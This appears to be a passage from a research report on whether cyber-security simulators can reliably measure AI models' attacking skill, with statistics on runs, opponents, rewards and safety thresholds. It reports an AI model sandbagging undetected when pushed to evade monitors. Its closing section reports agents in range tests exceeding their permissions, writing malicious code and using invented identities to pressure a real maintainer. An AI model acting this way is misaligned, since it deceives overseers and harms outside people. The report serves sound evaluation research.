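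One part of the program moved a defender agent from PrimAITE, a simulator, to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Hicks and colleagues describe PalisAIDE as a real system and relay a report that the move had "some success" but required significant engineering effort. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes PalisAIDE as a full virtualized cyber range on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agent was therefore moved to realistic machines, but not to a working military network.

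Frazer-Nash's account also shows that the transfer needed a lot of engineering. QinetiQ redesigned PrimAITE and expanded PalisAIDE from a simple prototype into a range that modeled a military scenario. It built a separate layer, ARCHON, to pass information between an agent and its environment and to collect data for evaluation. It also wrote wrappers (connecting code) so that the same agents could run in both PrimAITE and PalisAIDE. Independent evaluators tested the agents and sent their findings to the developers, who used them to improve the agents' performance.

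QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, an April 2025 account of the work, says the evaluators took the best defender from PrimAITE and tested it in PalisAIDE. They measured how far the defender allowed a military communication network to carry out its missions, with and without an attack under way. The comparison exposed gaps in how the two environments were configured and suggested that more varied training would make agents more robust. QinetiQ gives no performance figures, so its account shows that the transfer was possible but not how much performance the agent lost.

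A second project, CAESAR, imitates real tools more closely. Miles (2024) describes it in *AI vs. AI*. Its simulator and emulator are designed around the same commercial software. The blue agent acts through Elastic's endpoint security product and the red agent through Cobalt Strike, a toolkit that professional testers use to imitate attackers. Miles reports a first successful transfer from simulation to emulation, and estimates that the approach was over 1,000 times faster than training on a real system. The attacker's commands have real effects here, but the toolkit supplies those commands, so the test would still omit much of the work of building an attack.

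The program also tested a defender on physical equipment, including sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. During a real attack, the defender blocked the offending connections, and Miles, Farmer and colleagues judged its actions comparable to a human defender's.

These experiments suggest that, with enough engineering, an agent trained in a simulator can do useful work on real software. This strengthens the case for using gyms to prepare automated opponents, but it does little to show that a gym can rank attackers, because PrimAITE's transfer and the physical trial both involved defenders, and none of the projects compared attackers of differing skill.

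### What language models have done in gyms

The study by Rigaki and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it bears directly on whether gyms test hacking. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, attack NetSecGame without any training in the game. GPT-4 had to steal a particular piece of data and send it to an outside server. The small scenario had five servers and one user machine, and the full scenario had five of each. Addresses and data locations changed between episodes, and an episode ended if the defender detected the attacker.

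They compared GPT-4 with a program that had learned over 50,000 episodes by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and with two programs that moved at random. One of those avoided repeating itself. The success rates with a limit of 60 steps were:

| Attacker | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 50% |
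| Q-learning | 67% | 78% | 59% | 71% |
| Random, no repeats | 55% | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| Random | 13% | 3% | 19% | 2% |

A program with no hacking knowledge won more than half its undefended episodes in the small scenario just by not repeating actions. GPT-4 won all of its undefended episodes, yet AISI recalls that even the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks and the programs around the models differed. Still, the gym probably left out most of what made the other tasks hard, since the gap in performance is otherwise difficult to explain.

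The results with a defender are more favorable to gyms. Adding one to the full scenario cut the non-repeating program's success rate from 41% to 10%, so blind persistence rarely worked. GPT-4's success rate fell to 50%, partly because it sometimes scanned one host after another and triggered the defender. Rigaki and colleagues had not told it to avoid detection, so the drop may reflect its instructions as much as its ability. With 30 runs, the 50% figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 67%.

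Q-learning did better with a defender than without one. Rigaki and colleagues suggest that being caught during training helped the program learn a better policy. The result is consistent with the expectation that a defender lowers an attacker's chances, because that expectation is about the same attacker with and without a defender.

They also ran GPT-4 in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, where it took over a chain of ten machines in all ten runs. It needed 31 steps on average, compared with 22.3 for a trained agent, but earned a slightly higher reward (6,160.7 against 6,154.2) because the scenario gives points for some unnecessary actions. Ranking the two by reward alone would therefore put the less efficient attacker first.

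*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tested language models as defenders in CAGE 4. Castro, Campbell and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, translated each blue agent's observations into text and asked a language model for an action and a reason at every step. They compared four teams: inactive defenders, five language-model agents, five trained agents based on KEEP, and one language-model agent working with four trained ones. The attackers included variants that favored speed, stealth or disruption. Each condition ran for two episodes of 500 steps.

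The trained team scored −493 on average across the attackers (standard deviation 96), while a team of GPT-4o-mini agents scored −2,547 (standard deviation 499). Scores closer to zero are better. Experiments took 4,705 seconds on average with the all-GPT-4o-mini team and 45 with the trained team, but the turn-based simulator did not penalize the delay.

Much of the difference in scores may come from the set-up. Castro and colleagues wanted realistic reasoning, so they did not tell the models how the gym awarded points. They also omitted waiting from the list of actions, and their description of restoring a machine may have discouraged the models from doing it. The models also made mistakes of their own, such as confusing which agent had sent a warning. Two episodes per condition are too few to compare scores precisely, and the models were lightweight and have long been surpassed by newer systems.

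In one case the score seems to be at fault. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting critical services, the GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than no defenders. Castro and colleagues argue that the reward did not properly reflect the network's security, because it measures lost availability and barely penalizes an intruder who quietly holds high privileges.

Orange's later *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware* provides code, prompts and logs from a comparison of language-model defenders with a trained baseline in CybORG++. The comparison covers several models, prompting strategies, attackers and network layouts, and other researchers can use these materials to test how much a result depends on the wording of the prompt.

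A model with little practical hacking skill scored high in NetSecGame, while models that were not given the scoring rules scored low in CAGE 4. Neither study tested the same models on a cyber range, so neither can show whether higher gym scores predict better performance against real software.

### A study that could settle it

A direct comparison would run the same models on three versions of one network. In the first, a simulator, the model would choose actions from a menu. The second would keep the menu but carry out each choice on real machines. The third would use the same machines but let the model type any command. Each version would run with and without a defender, and the model's goal would stay the same throughout.

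Comparing the simulated menu with the emulated menu would isolate the effect of virtualization. Comparing the emulated menu with free commands would isolate the effect of limiting the model's actions, which is the main point in dispute. The defender would need the same information and powers in all three versions, or differences in its play would distort both comparisons.

The researchers could then rank the models by their success in each version and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

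ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means both versions rank the models identically, and a value near 0 means one ranking does not predict the other. With twelve models, if each swapped places with one neighbor, ρ would be about 0.96. A correlation below about 0.59 could easily arise by chance in a sample that small. The formula assumes no ties, so the network must be hard enough that the strongest models do not all score 100% and easy enough that the weakest do not all score zero.

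A high correlation between gym and range scores would not be enough to show that the gym measures hacking skill, because newer models tend to do better at almost everything. Their chess scores might also correlate with their range scores. The study should therefore include a planning game unrelated to security and test whether the gym predicts range results better than the game does. Models with similar general ability but different hacking skill would be particularly informative.

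The researchers should also test whether adding a defender has the same effect in the simulator as on real machines. If a defender cuts one model's success by 60 percentage points in the simulator and another's by 10, they should check for the same pattern on real machines. A gym that predicted the real drops would be valuable even if it could not measure exploitation, since evaluators could test exploitation separately on an undefended range.

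The testing would take considerable but manageable time. Running twelve models on two emulated versions under two defense conditions, with ten attempts at each combination, would require 480 runs. At six hours per run, the runs would take 120 days on one range or 12 days on ten copies of it. The simulated runs would add comparatively little time.

If the rankings agreed across all three versions, evaluators could screen models with the simulator alone. If the rankings differed only when models could type their own commands, the menu of actions would be the problem, and better simulation would not fix it. For a safety test, though, exceptions matter more than average agreement. One model that failed in the gym and then broke into the real machines would be a stronger reason not to rely on the gym than several models that swapped places near the top.

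## Whether scores against an opponent are repeatable and comparable

A score against an opponent depends on both the attacker and the defender. When a model's win rate on a defended network rises from one year to the next, the attacker may have improved or the defender may have become weaker. This ambiguity arises in every gym, and in every range with an active defender, but not in a fixed puzzle.

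The invented numbers below show how much a model's score depends on the choice of opponent. A stronger model appears each year, and each year's new defenders improve just as fast. The evaluator also keeps two fixed panels of defenders, one from year 1 and one from year 3.

| Model (invented win rates) | Against that year's defenders | Against the year-1 panel | Against the year-3 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
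| Year 1 | 50% | 50% | Not tested |
| Year 2 | 51% | 76% | 24% |
| Year 3 | 49% | 91% | 50% |
| Year 4 | 50% | 97% | 76% |
| Year 5 | 50% | 99% | 91% |

Scored against each year's new defenders, the attacking models show no change over five years. Those scores fairly describe the balance between the best attackers and the best defenders, but they are a poor guide to danger because many organizations run old defenses. Against the year-1 panel of defenders, the same models go from winning half their attacks to winning nearly all of them, and the panel is close to saturation by year 4.

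### Frozen panels, replacements and ratings

The simplest remedy is to test every attacker against the same fixed set of opponents. A higher score then means a better attacker, at least against those opponents, but eventually the top attackers will all score near the maximum and the test will no longer distinguish between them.

An evaluator can then replace the panel, provided that some models play against both the old one and the new one. In the invented table, the year-3 model wins 91% of its attacks on the old panel (odds of about 10 to 1) and 50% on the new one (odds of 1 to 1), so its odds fall by a factor of about ten. The year-2 model's odds fall by about the same factor, from about 3 to 1 to about 1 to 3. Because the two models give similar factors, the evaluator can use a factor of ten to convert later scores. The year-5 model has odds of 10 to 1 against the new panel, so it should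 have odds of about 100 to 1 against the old one, which is a 99% win rate.

The conversion fails if the panels test different skills. Suppose the new defenders are much better at noticing scans but no better at anything else. A noisy model's score would then fall far more than a stealthy one's, and no single conversion factor would fit both. The overlap should therefore include models with different attack styles.

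Ratings go further and combine results from many pairings. In the Elo system used in chess, each player has a rating R, and the chance that attacker A beats defender D is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_D − R_A)/400))

A player rated 400 points above its opponent is predicted to win with odds of 10 to 1. Not every attacker has to meet every defender, and new players can join at any time. But the predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so they stay the same if every attacker and defender improves by 200 points. The evaluator therefore has to keep some frozen players in the pool to fix the scale.

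Ratings also assume that one number can describe a player's strength. Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *No One Architecture Fits All*, found a case where this assumption breaks down. They compared attackers trained by reinforcement learning with attackers run by language models, using frozen defenders in CAGE 4 and in CyberWheel networks of two sizes. Each attacker played 200 episodes in each setting and succeeded if it disrupted at least one machine. The best results of each kind were:

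| Setting | Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| CyberWheel, 100 hosts | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| CyberWheel, 1,010 hosts | 0.0% | 55.0% |

The gaps are too large to be chance, but they do not show what caused the reversal, because the settings differed in several ways at once. Each setting had its own defender, and an attacker on the largest network could not leave the section where it started. On that network, the trained attackers broke into machines but almost never gained full control of them.

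Averaging the three settings gives 53% for reinforcement learning and 41% for the language model. These averages do not show that the trained attackers never succeeded on the largest network. An evaluator who publishes a rating should publish the full grid of results with it.

### How many runs a comparison takes

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's undefended range Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. To find how low its true success rate could be, an assessor can look for the rate p at which 12 straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

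p¹² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.74

The exact 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. (A one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% error in the lower tail, is 78%.)

Twelve runs are enough to detect a large effect. If AISI added a security team and the model then succeeded in 7 or fewer of 12 runs, the drop would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but a drop to 8 would not be.

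Smaller differences need many more runs. To tell a success rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the number of runs needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
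| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 76% and 91% | 93 |
| 97% and 99% | 766 |

The last two rows use the invented models of years 4 and 5. Telling these models apart takes 93 runs of each against the newer panel and 766 against the saturated one, so replacing a panel before it saturates saves a great deal of testing.

Running Zero Energy 385 times would take about 250 days on one range and cost about $65,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost. A gym could run 385 episodes in under 12 hours on one modest server at the pace that the organizers of CAGE Challenge 4 required. A frontier model would be much slower than the small programs that entered that contest, but language models can still play many episodes. They played 1,800 of the 3,600 that Shaikh and colleagues ran. With 200 episodes per attacker, that study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and about 64%.

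Evaluators can reduce the number of episodes further by giving two models the same seeds. If the models' results on matching seeds had a correlation of 0.5, the 385 episodes would fall to 193. The reduction may be smaller in practice, since the two games diverge as soon as the models choose different moves.

Speed makes it easy to run many episodes, but an assessor also needs enough defenders. Suppose a model plays thousands of episodes against five defenders and wins 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of them. Its average of 60% is very precise for those five. If the assessor treats the five as a sample of all similar defenders, however, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 31% to 89%. Narrowing that interval would take more defenders, since more episodes would hardly change it. The problem is worse in range experiments. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, tested two defenders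 on their professional ranges and ran each pairing once.

### Commercial defenses that change between runs

Real security products are harder to hold constant than the frozen defenders in a gym. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) installed Microsoft Defender XDR, a leading commercial product that includes EDR, on an eight-host lab network. They attacked the network with NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. They mainly wanted to test a method for evaluating automated defenders. As a sample comparison, they had two language models choose the Microsoft product's settings between attacks. Each attack took one to two hours, and an experiment run could take up to four.

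Defender XDR includes an automatic-response component that can restrict accounts and isolate machines. In early trials, alerts left over from previous attacks built up and raised the machines' risk ratings. The component then shut down later attacks so early that several runs in a row produced almost no useful data. In a dangerous capability assessment, the same fault would make whichever model was tested second look weak.

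Prinos and Brush responded with a clean-up routine that closed old alerts, released isolated machines and reset the risk ratings. They still had to release restricted accounts by hand.

Before the full clean-up was introduced, the component logged 111 containment events in one baseline attack and 991 in another two days later, under the same settings. Leftover alerts may explain part of that ninefold increase, but the counts still varied widely after the clean-up was in place. In the final pair of trials, the baseline attack set off 71 containment events. One language model's only decision was to leave a protection switched off, as it already was, yet the next attack set off 924. The other model's last attack followed the same baseline and set off 34.

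These counts do not measure how well the defense worked. NodeZero varied its route from run to run, and an attacker that keeps retrying a blocked action produces many events. An assessor who saw only the totals could not tell whether the attacker or the product had changed.

Keeping the defense realistic conflicted with keeping it constant. Prinos and Brush turned off Microsoft's cloud-based detection because Microsoft updates it on its own schedule. This made the defense more repeatable but less like a real company's. They left automatic response fully on because that is the default setting, and accepted the variation it caused. Automatic response restricted almost no accounts other than the one NodeZero used as its first foothold, so a different starting account might have produced different results.

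An evaluator cannot freeze a product that its vendor updates remotely, but can measure how much it changes, for example by running an older model with a known record on the same days as the new one, in random order. If both models do worse on Thursday than on Monday, the defense has probably changed. Including the older model doubles the number of runs. Open-source security tools with fixed rules are easier to freeze, so they suit comparisons between years, while a commercial product is better for testing how a model performs against defenses that companies use now.

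The product's logs are a weak basis for scoring stealth. For some rules, the product reports repeated activity by the same process only once an hour, so the logs can undercount blocks. One rule meant to catch password theft fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows activity. An assessor would need a separate record of what the attacker did, like the one Prinos and Brush had from NodeZero.

### Contests with two live sides

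In an attack-and-defense contest, each team receives an identical vulnerable machine and must protect it while breaking into the other team's. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches, each lasting 15 minutes, on Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, played for both teams, with one agent attacking and one defending on each.

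The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases (54%), while the attacking agents broke in 13 times (28%). However, some patches came with broken services. When the researchers counted a patch only if the machine's services had stayed available, the defenders' success rate fell to 24%, and the difference between attack and defense was no longer significant. The study is too small to show that the two are equal, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 14-point advantage for defense to a 22-point advantage for attack.

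The matches are more useful as a test of repeatability. The same model played both sides, so a win could not reflect a better model, yet 11 of the 23 matches had a winner. Four machines appear twice in the results, and on three of them the outcome changed the second time, including one where each team won once.

Team 2 won nine of the 11 decisive matches. If the two sides had equal chances, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this may be luck. But the researchers did not randomize the order of the agents, and an unnoticed advantage for one side is also possible. Having the teams swap sides and replay each match would keep such an advantage from favoring one team.

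The scoring also makes a win hard to interpret. Only three of the 11 wins involved a captured flag. The other eight went to the team whose services stayed up longer. Defending agents often caused their own outages by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, so an attacker could win because the opposing team's defender had damaged its own machine.

More matches would have been affordable, since 385 would have cost roughly $3,250 at an average of about $8 per match for both teams. But the platform closed this contest format in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the study there. The risk of losing access to a test that someone else runs is one reason for an evaluator to own its opponents and networks.

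Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, changed the opponent while keeping one player the same. That player was alias1, a model from the security company Alias Robotics, where the researchers work. On ten machines, with all models using the same software framework, its results were:

| Opponent of alias1 | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
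| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Ten matches between alias1 and each opponent are far too few to be confident in the ranking these results suggest, with GPT-5 first and Claude Sonnet 4 last. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also never played each other. The results also vary by machine. On an easy one called Cowsay, alias1 beat GPT-5 and lost to Claude Sonnet 4, while the reverse happened on two harder ones.

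In another set of matches, each model used its own company's software framework. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that alias1 in the Alias framework scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best combination, and conclude that matching the model to the right framework matters a great deal. That figure is inflated because it compares alias1's best scores from four matchups with the scores each rival earned in one. Averaged over the matchups, alias1 earned 69.6% of the available points and the next best combinations earned 42.6%, a ratio of about 1.6. These matches used only two machines, and alias1 had already beaten GPT-5 on both.

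The model and the framework also changed together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The framework still affects scores, since it determines how a model divides its work and what information it retains. An assessor should name the framework when reporting a model's score, and should hold both the defender's model and its framework constant.

Human attackers add a further complication because they choose their targets. Anthropic's account of seven competitions that its model Claude entered in 2025 includes two in which teams defended networks against live human attackers. Claude came 10th of 28 in an eight-hour qualifier and 6th of 9 in the two-day regional round. But in the qualifier, the attackers pursued Claude less aggressively than they pursued the human teams, and in the regional round, Claude did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. Claude's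 tools also differed between rounds because Anthropic had accidentally given it an outdated one for the qualifier.

The 2026 national final had a similar problem. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that an Anthropic team of up to 32 AI agents finished seventh of 11. Two members of the attacking team worked only against the AI agents and relied heavily on Claude Code, while their colleagues attacked the students, so the teams were ranked together despite facing different attackers. In a gym, every defender can face the same attacker from the same starting position.

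Live contests expose failures that no designer would think to include. In the regional round, one server played an animated aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The text drawings of fish filled Claude's working memory, and Claude kept forgetting that it was trying to log in. If such a defender served as the opponent in an assessment, an attacker would gain an undefended server, and that gain would not be evidence of the attacker's skill.

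### What a reward total hides

Ranking attackers by average reward can give the wrong order even when the opponent, network and framework are fixed. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained 25 defenders under each of several reward schemes in YAWNING-TITAN and in MiniCAGE, the fast, debugged copy of CAGE 2. They tested each defender for 1,000 episodes. To compare schemes that award points differently, they counted compromised machines directly.

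Gyms usually calculate the reward at the end of each step, after both sides have moved. If Red takes a third machine and Blue immediately restores it, the reward reflects only two compromised machines. Bates and colleagues therefore record the larger of two counts:

Score = max(compromised machines during the step, compromised machines at its end)

In this example, the score is 3. The difference matters to an assessor because an intruder may need only a moment on a machine to copy a password.

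The order of moves also changes the results. Under one simple reward scheme in YAWNING-TITAN, the average number of compromised machines per step was 0.90 when Red moved first and 0.27 when Blue moved first. It rose to 6.91 when the order was random, which sometimes let Red move twice in a row. Two laboratories that tested the same attacker with different move orders could reach very different conclusions about it.

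Blue's reward can even get worse when fewer machines are compromised. Under a more complex reward scheme with penalties for Blue's actions, the average number of compromised machines was 5.7 when Red moved first and 4.0 when Blue moved first, yet Blue's average reward was slightly worse when Blue moved first (−664 against −658).

The MiniCAGE results show how this could affect an assessment. The table compares defenders trained on the default CAGE reward with defenders that earned a point for each step on which Red was still in the user section and had compromised no machines. Both groups faced the scripted B-line attacker.

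| Average per 100-step episode | Default reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Times Red gained full control of the operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Times Red gained full control of a support server | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Times Red gained full control of a user machine | 4.20 | 20.64 |

Defenders trained on the default reward allowed fewer disruptions than those trained on the simple reward. But Red gained full control of a server about 30 times per episode against the default-reward defenders, and fewer than twice against the others. Which defenders are harder to beat therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to cause disruption or steal data from the servers.

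Judged by the number of compromised machines, which defenders were safer depends on whether we compare averages or worst cases. In MiniCAGE, an average of 1.29 machines per step were compromised under the simple reward and 1.41 under the default one, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. In the worst 5% of cases, the figures were 3.11 under the simple reward and 2.02 under the default. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards partly because they lower the risk of very bad outcomes. Their YAWNING-TITAN results support that claim, but these MiniCAGE figures do not.

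Shaikh and colleagues compared attackers by how far each attack got rather than by total reward, because they had designed the reward differently for different attackers. In CAGE 4, an attacker built from two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models gained full control of at least one machine in all 200 episodes but disrupted a machine in only 2% of them. The CAGE 4 reward penalizes Blue for disruption and failed user activity but not for the intrusion itself, so an average reward would make this attacker look almost harmless.

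An average also hides how the damage is spread across episodes. Suppose one attacker takes 10 points from Blue in every episode, while another takes 100 points in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both average 10. An assessor concerned with severe harm would want to know about the second attacker's one success, which a record of each episode would show.

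## Which safety decisions a gym result could support

A realistic, repeatable score is of little use unless the assessor knows which decision it should change. Developers often tie their decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company commits to adding safeguards or holding back a release. How much a gym could help depends on how those thresholds are worded and what evidence would show that a model has crossed one.

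### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

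In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Earlier models had reached only High, the level below. The company tightened its internal security before it had a firm answer. On September 1 it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and adding monitoring that could stop unauthorized actions. Suspicion was therefore enough to justify some precautions, and an inexpensive test could raise that suspicion even if it could never settle whether a model had crossed the threshold.

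OpenAI set out its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It had retired its capture-the-flag tasks as saturated and replaced them with harder benchmarks. One of these, SRE-Bench, asks a model to work out what 262 programs do without seeing their source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Another, ExploitGym, is a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks with no network to defend, despite its name.)

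High scores were not conclusive, because the model might have memorized published flaws. In one ExploitBench task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different one it recalled from public records. OpenAI therefore built a private version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data cutoff.

The strongest evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without offering ideas. The model produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. A gym designer cannot correct for missing protections as directly, because an invented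 network has no public release to test against.

The judgment still required interpretation because the exploit condition refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI described two expert-led tests and withheld the product names. Irregular, the outside evaluator, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets of results are compatible because the targets differed and OpenAI let its model use the web and up to 64 helper agents, but the case for Critical relies heavily on the company's own tests.

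None of the tests OpenAI listed involved a security team fighting back, and neither condition in its threshold mentions detection. According to Thesis9, AISI later treated the undefended Zero Energy result as support for the whole-attack condition. OpenAI's threshold therefore does not explicitly require an opponent, which is the main thing a gym adds. A gym with a fixed menu also cannot test for the unknown flaws or novel attacks that the threshold requires.

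### Attack stages and the attacker's costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a framework that allows more use of evidence from gyms. They argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the resources needed for attacks that used to demand time and expertise. They chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and ransomware, from over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then used incident records and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most resources from attackers, and selected tests for those stages.

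The framework divides an attack into seven stages. The CAGE gyms cover them unevenly:

| Stage | What the CAGE gyms include |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | Scans that return ready-made results |
| Weaponization (preparing tools) | Nothing |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | Chance phishing events in CAGE 4 |
| Exploitation | A menu choice with preset rules |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | A first foothold that Blue cannot remove |
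| Command and control (directing captured machines) | Automatic |
| Actions on objectives | Disrupting servers |

Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much a model reduces the time, skill and effort that each stage requires, compared with people working without it. They also want tests to include realistic obstacles such as noisy data and active defenses. In practice, they ran 50 private capture-the-flag tasks and reported solve rates, so they still had to judge how a solve rate translates into less time, skill and effort.

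An invented example shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of skilled work: 60 to develop exploits, 15 to move through the network and 25 for everything else. A model that cuts the work of moving through the network by 90% saves 13.5% of the total, while one that cuts exploit development by 90% saves 54%. Once exploit development takes only 6 days, the whole attack takes 46, and the same improvement in moving through the network saves 29% of that time. A gym that tests only movement through the network therefore becomes more relevant as models automate the other work.

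Test results suggest that this shift may be under way. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of tasks on operational security, which includes evading detection, but only about 6% of tasks on exploiting vulnerabilities. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved every short exploitation task that Irregular set but failed about half its attempts at evasion. The weaker skill has changed from exploitation to evasion, although the tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable.

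Costs also put a defender's success in perspective. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, the expected cost of one success is

c / q

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168. If a security team stopped nine attempts in ten, a success would still cost only about $1,680, assuming that failures cost as much as successes and that attempts are independent. Those assumptions may nearly hold for a criminal who can choose among thousands of companies, but not for a spy who needs one particular company, because its security team may close the way in after the first alert. An assessor should therefore report q alongside the type of attacker, since a defender that deters the spy may do little to hinder the criminal.

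### Inference from success and failure

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do. An assessor can also make statistical predictions about similar tasks from the same set. It is unclear how far the ability carries over to a different setting. A win at CAGE 4 therefore doesn't show that a model can break into a real network, because that also takes skills the gym leaves out.

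A failure is just as hard to interpret. The interface may have discarded the model's moves, or the menu may have lacked the method it would have used. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught.

The invented figures below show how these problems affect an assessor's conclusions. Before the test, the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous. A dangerous model passes the gym 95% of the time, and a harmless one passes 60% of the time because the gym is easy. In the last column, a faulty interface makes half of all models fail regardless of skill.

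| Chance that the model is dangerous | Good interface | Faulty interface |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a pass | 28% | 28% |
| After a failure | 3% | 16% |

A pass is very weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because harmless models often pass too. A failure is reassuring only if the interface works, so assessors need to check the interface before they take comfort in a low score.

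Even the 3% chance of danger may be too high to justify dropping safeguards. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 100 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%, so neither gym result would change the decision.

### Narrower claims that a gym could support

A gym is better suited to questions about tactics. One is whether a model trades speed against noise sensibly. The fast, noisy scan and the slow, quiet one in CAGE 4 could test this. If each alert sets the attacker back by k steps on average, the expected costs in steps are

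aggressive: 1 + 0.75k

stealthy: 3 + 0.25k

The two are equal when k = 4, so a sensible attacker scans aggressively when alerts set it back less than four steps and stealthily when they set it back more. An evaluator could make the defender respond faster or slower and see whether the model switches near that point. A model that always scanned aggressively would show poor judgment or have misunderstood the rules.

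To apply that finding outside the gym, the evaluator would need to measure how long comparable scans take on real machines and how often common security products detect them, then set the gym's probabilities to match. Without this calibration, the test shows only that the model can solve a small optimization problem.

An evaluator could also test whether a model plans differently when someone might catch it, by running the same network with and without a defender. The model might, for example, leave a closely watched machine alone or wait for a busier period. The instructions would have to tell the model to avoid detection. The evaluator would also have to check that models with better tactics in the gym see their success rates fall less when defenders join a real range.

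A gym could also serve as an alarm during development. If a new version of a model did much better than the last one against the same defenders, the developer could schedule a range test sooner. A simple way to check the alarm is to try it on past models. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same in a gym, for instance, that gym would have missed the jump between them seen on Zero Energy. Even if the gym shows no jump, the developer should still run any range test it had already planned, because the new version might have improved at something the gym leaves out.

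An emulation-backed gym could support stronger claims. If the menu supplies ready-made exploits, a success shows that the model can chain known attacks and get past a particular security product. This evidence could help a developer decide whether to restrict some abilities to vetted users. The evaluator would have to configure the product as real companies do, confirm that the flaws being exploited are still common, and time human experts on the same network to estimate how much work the model saves.

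If the model can type its own commands and the machines run current, fully patched software, a success could count toward the condition in OpenAI's threshold that covers whole attacks. A failure would be weak evidence of safety unless the model had enough time and tokens, and suitable tools.

### Containment

Safety during the test is another reason to prefer simulation. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organizations while it was comparing two cyber ranges. It had tested seven models on them in 122 runs. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

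The agent that went furthest wrote malicious code for an open-source project, then invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents reached the internet through access that AISI had deliberately given them for downloading tools, not by breaking out of their isolated environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

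Open internet access can also spoil the measurements. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The usual confidence intervals assume that runs are independent, and these runs no longer were.

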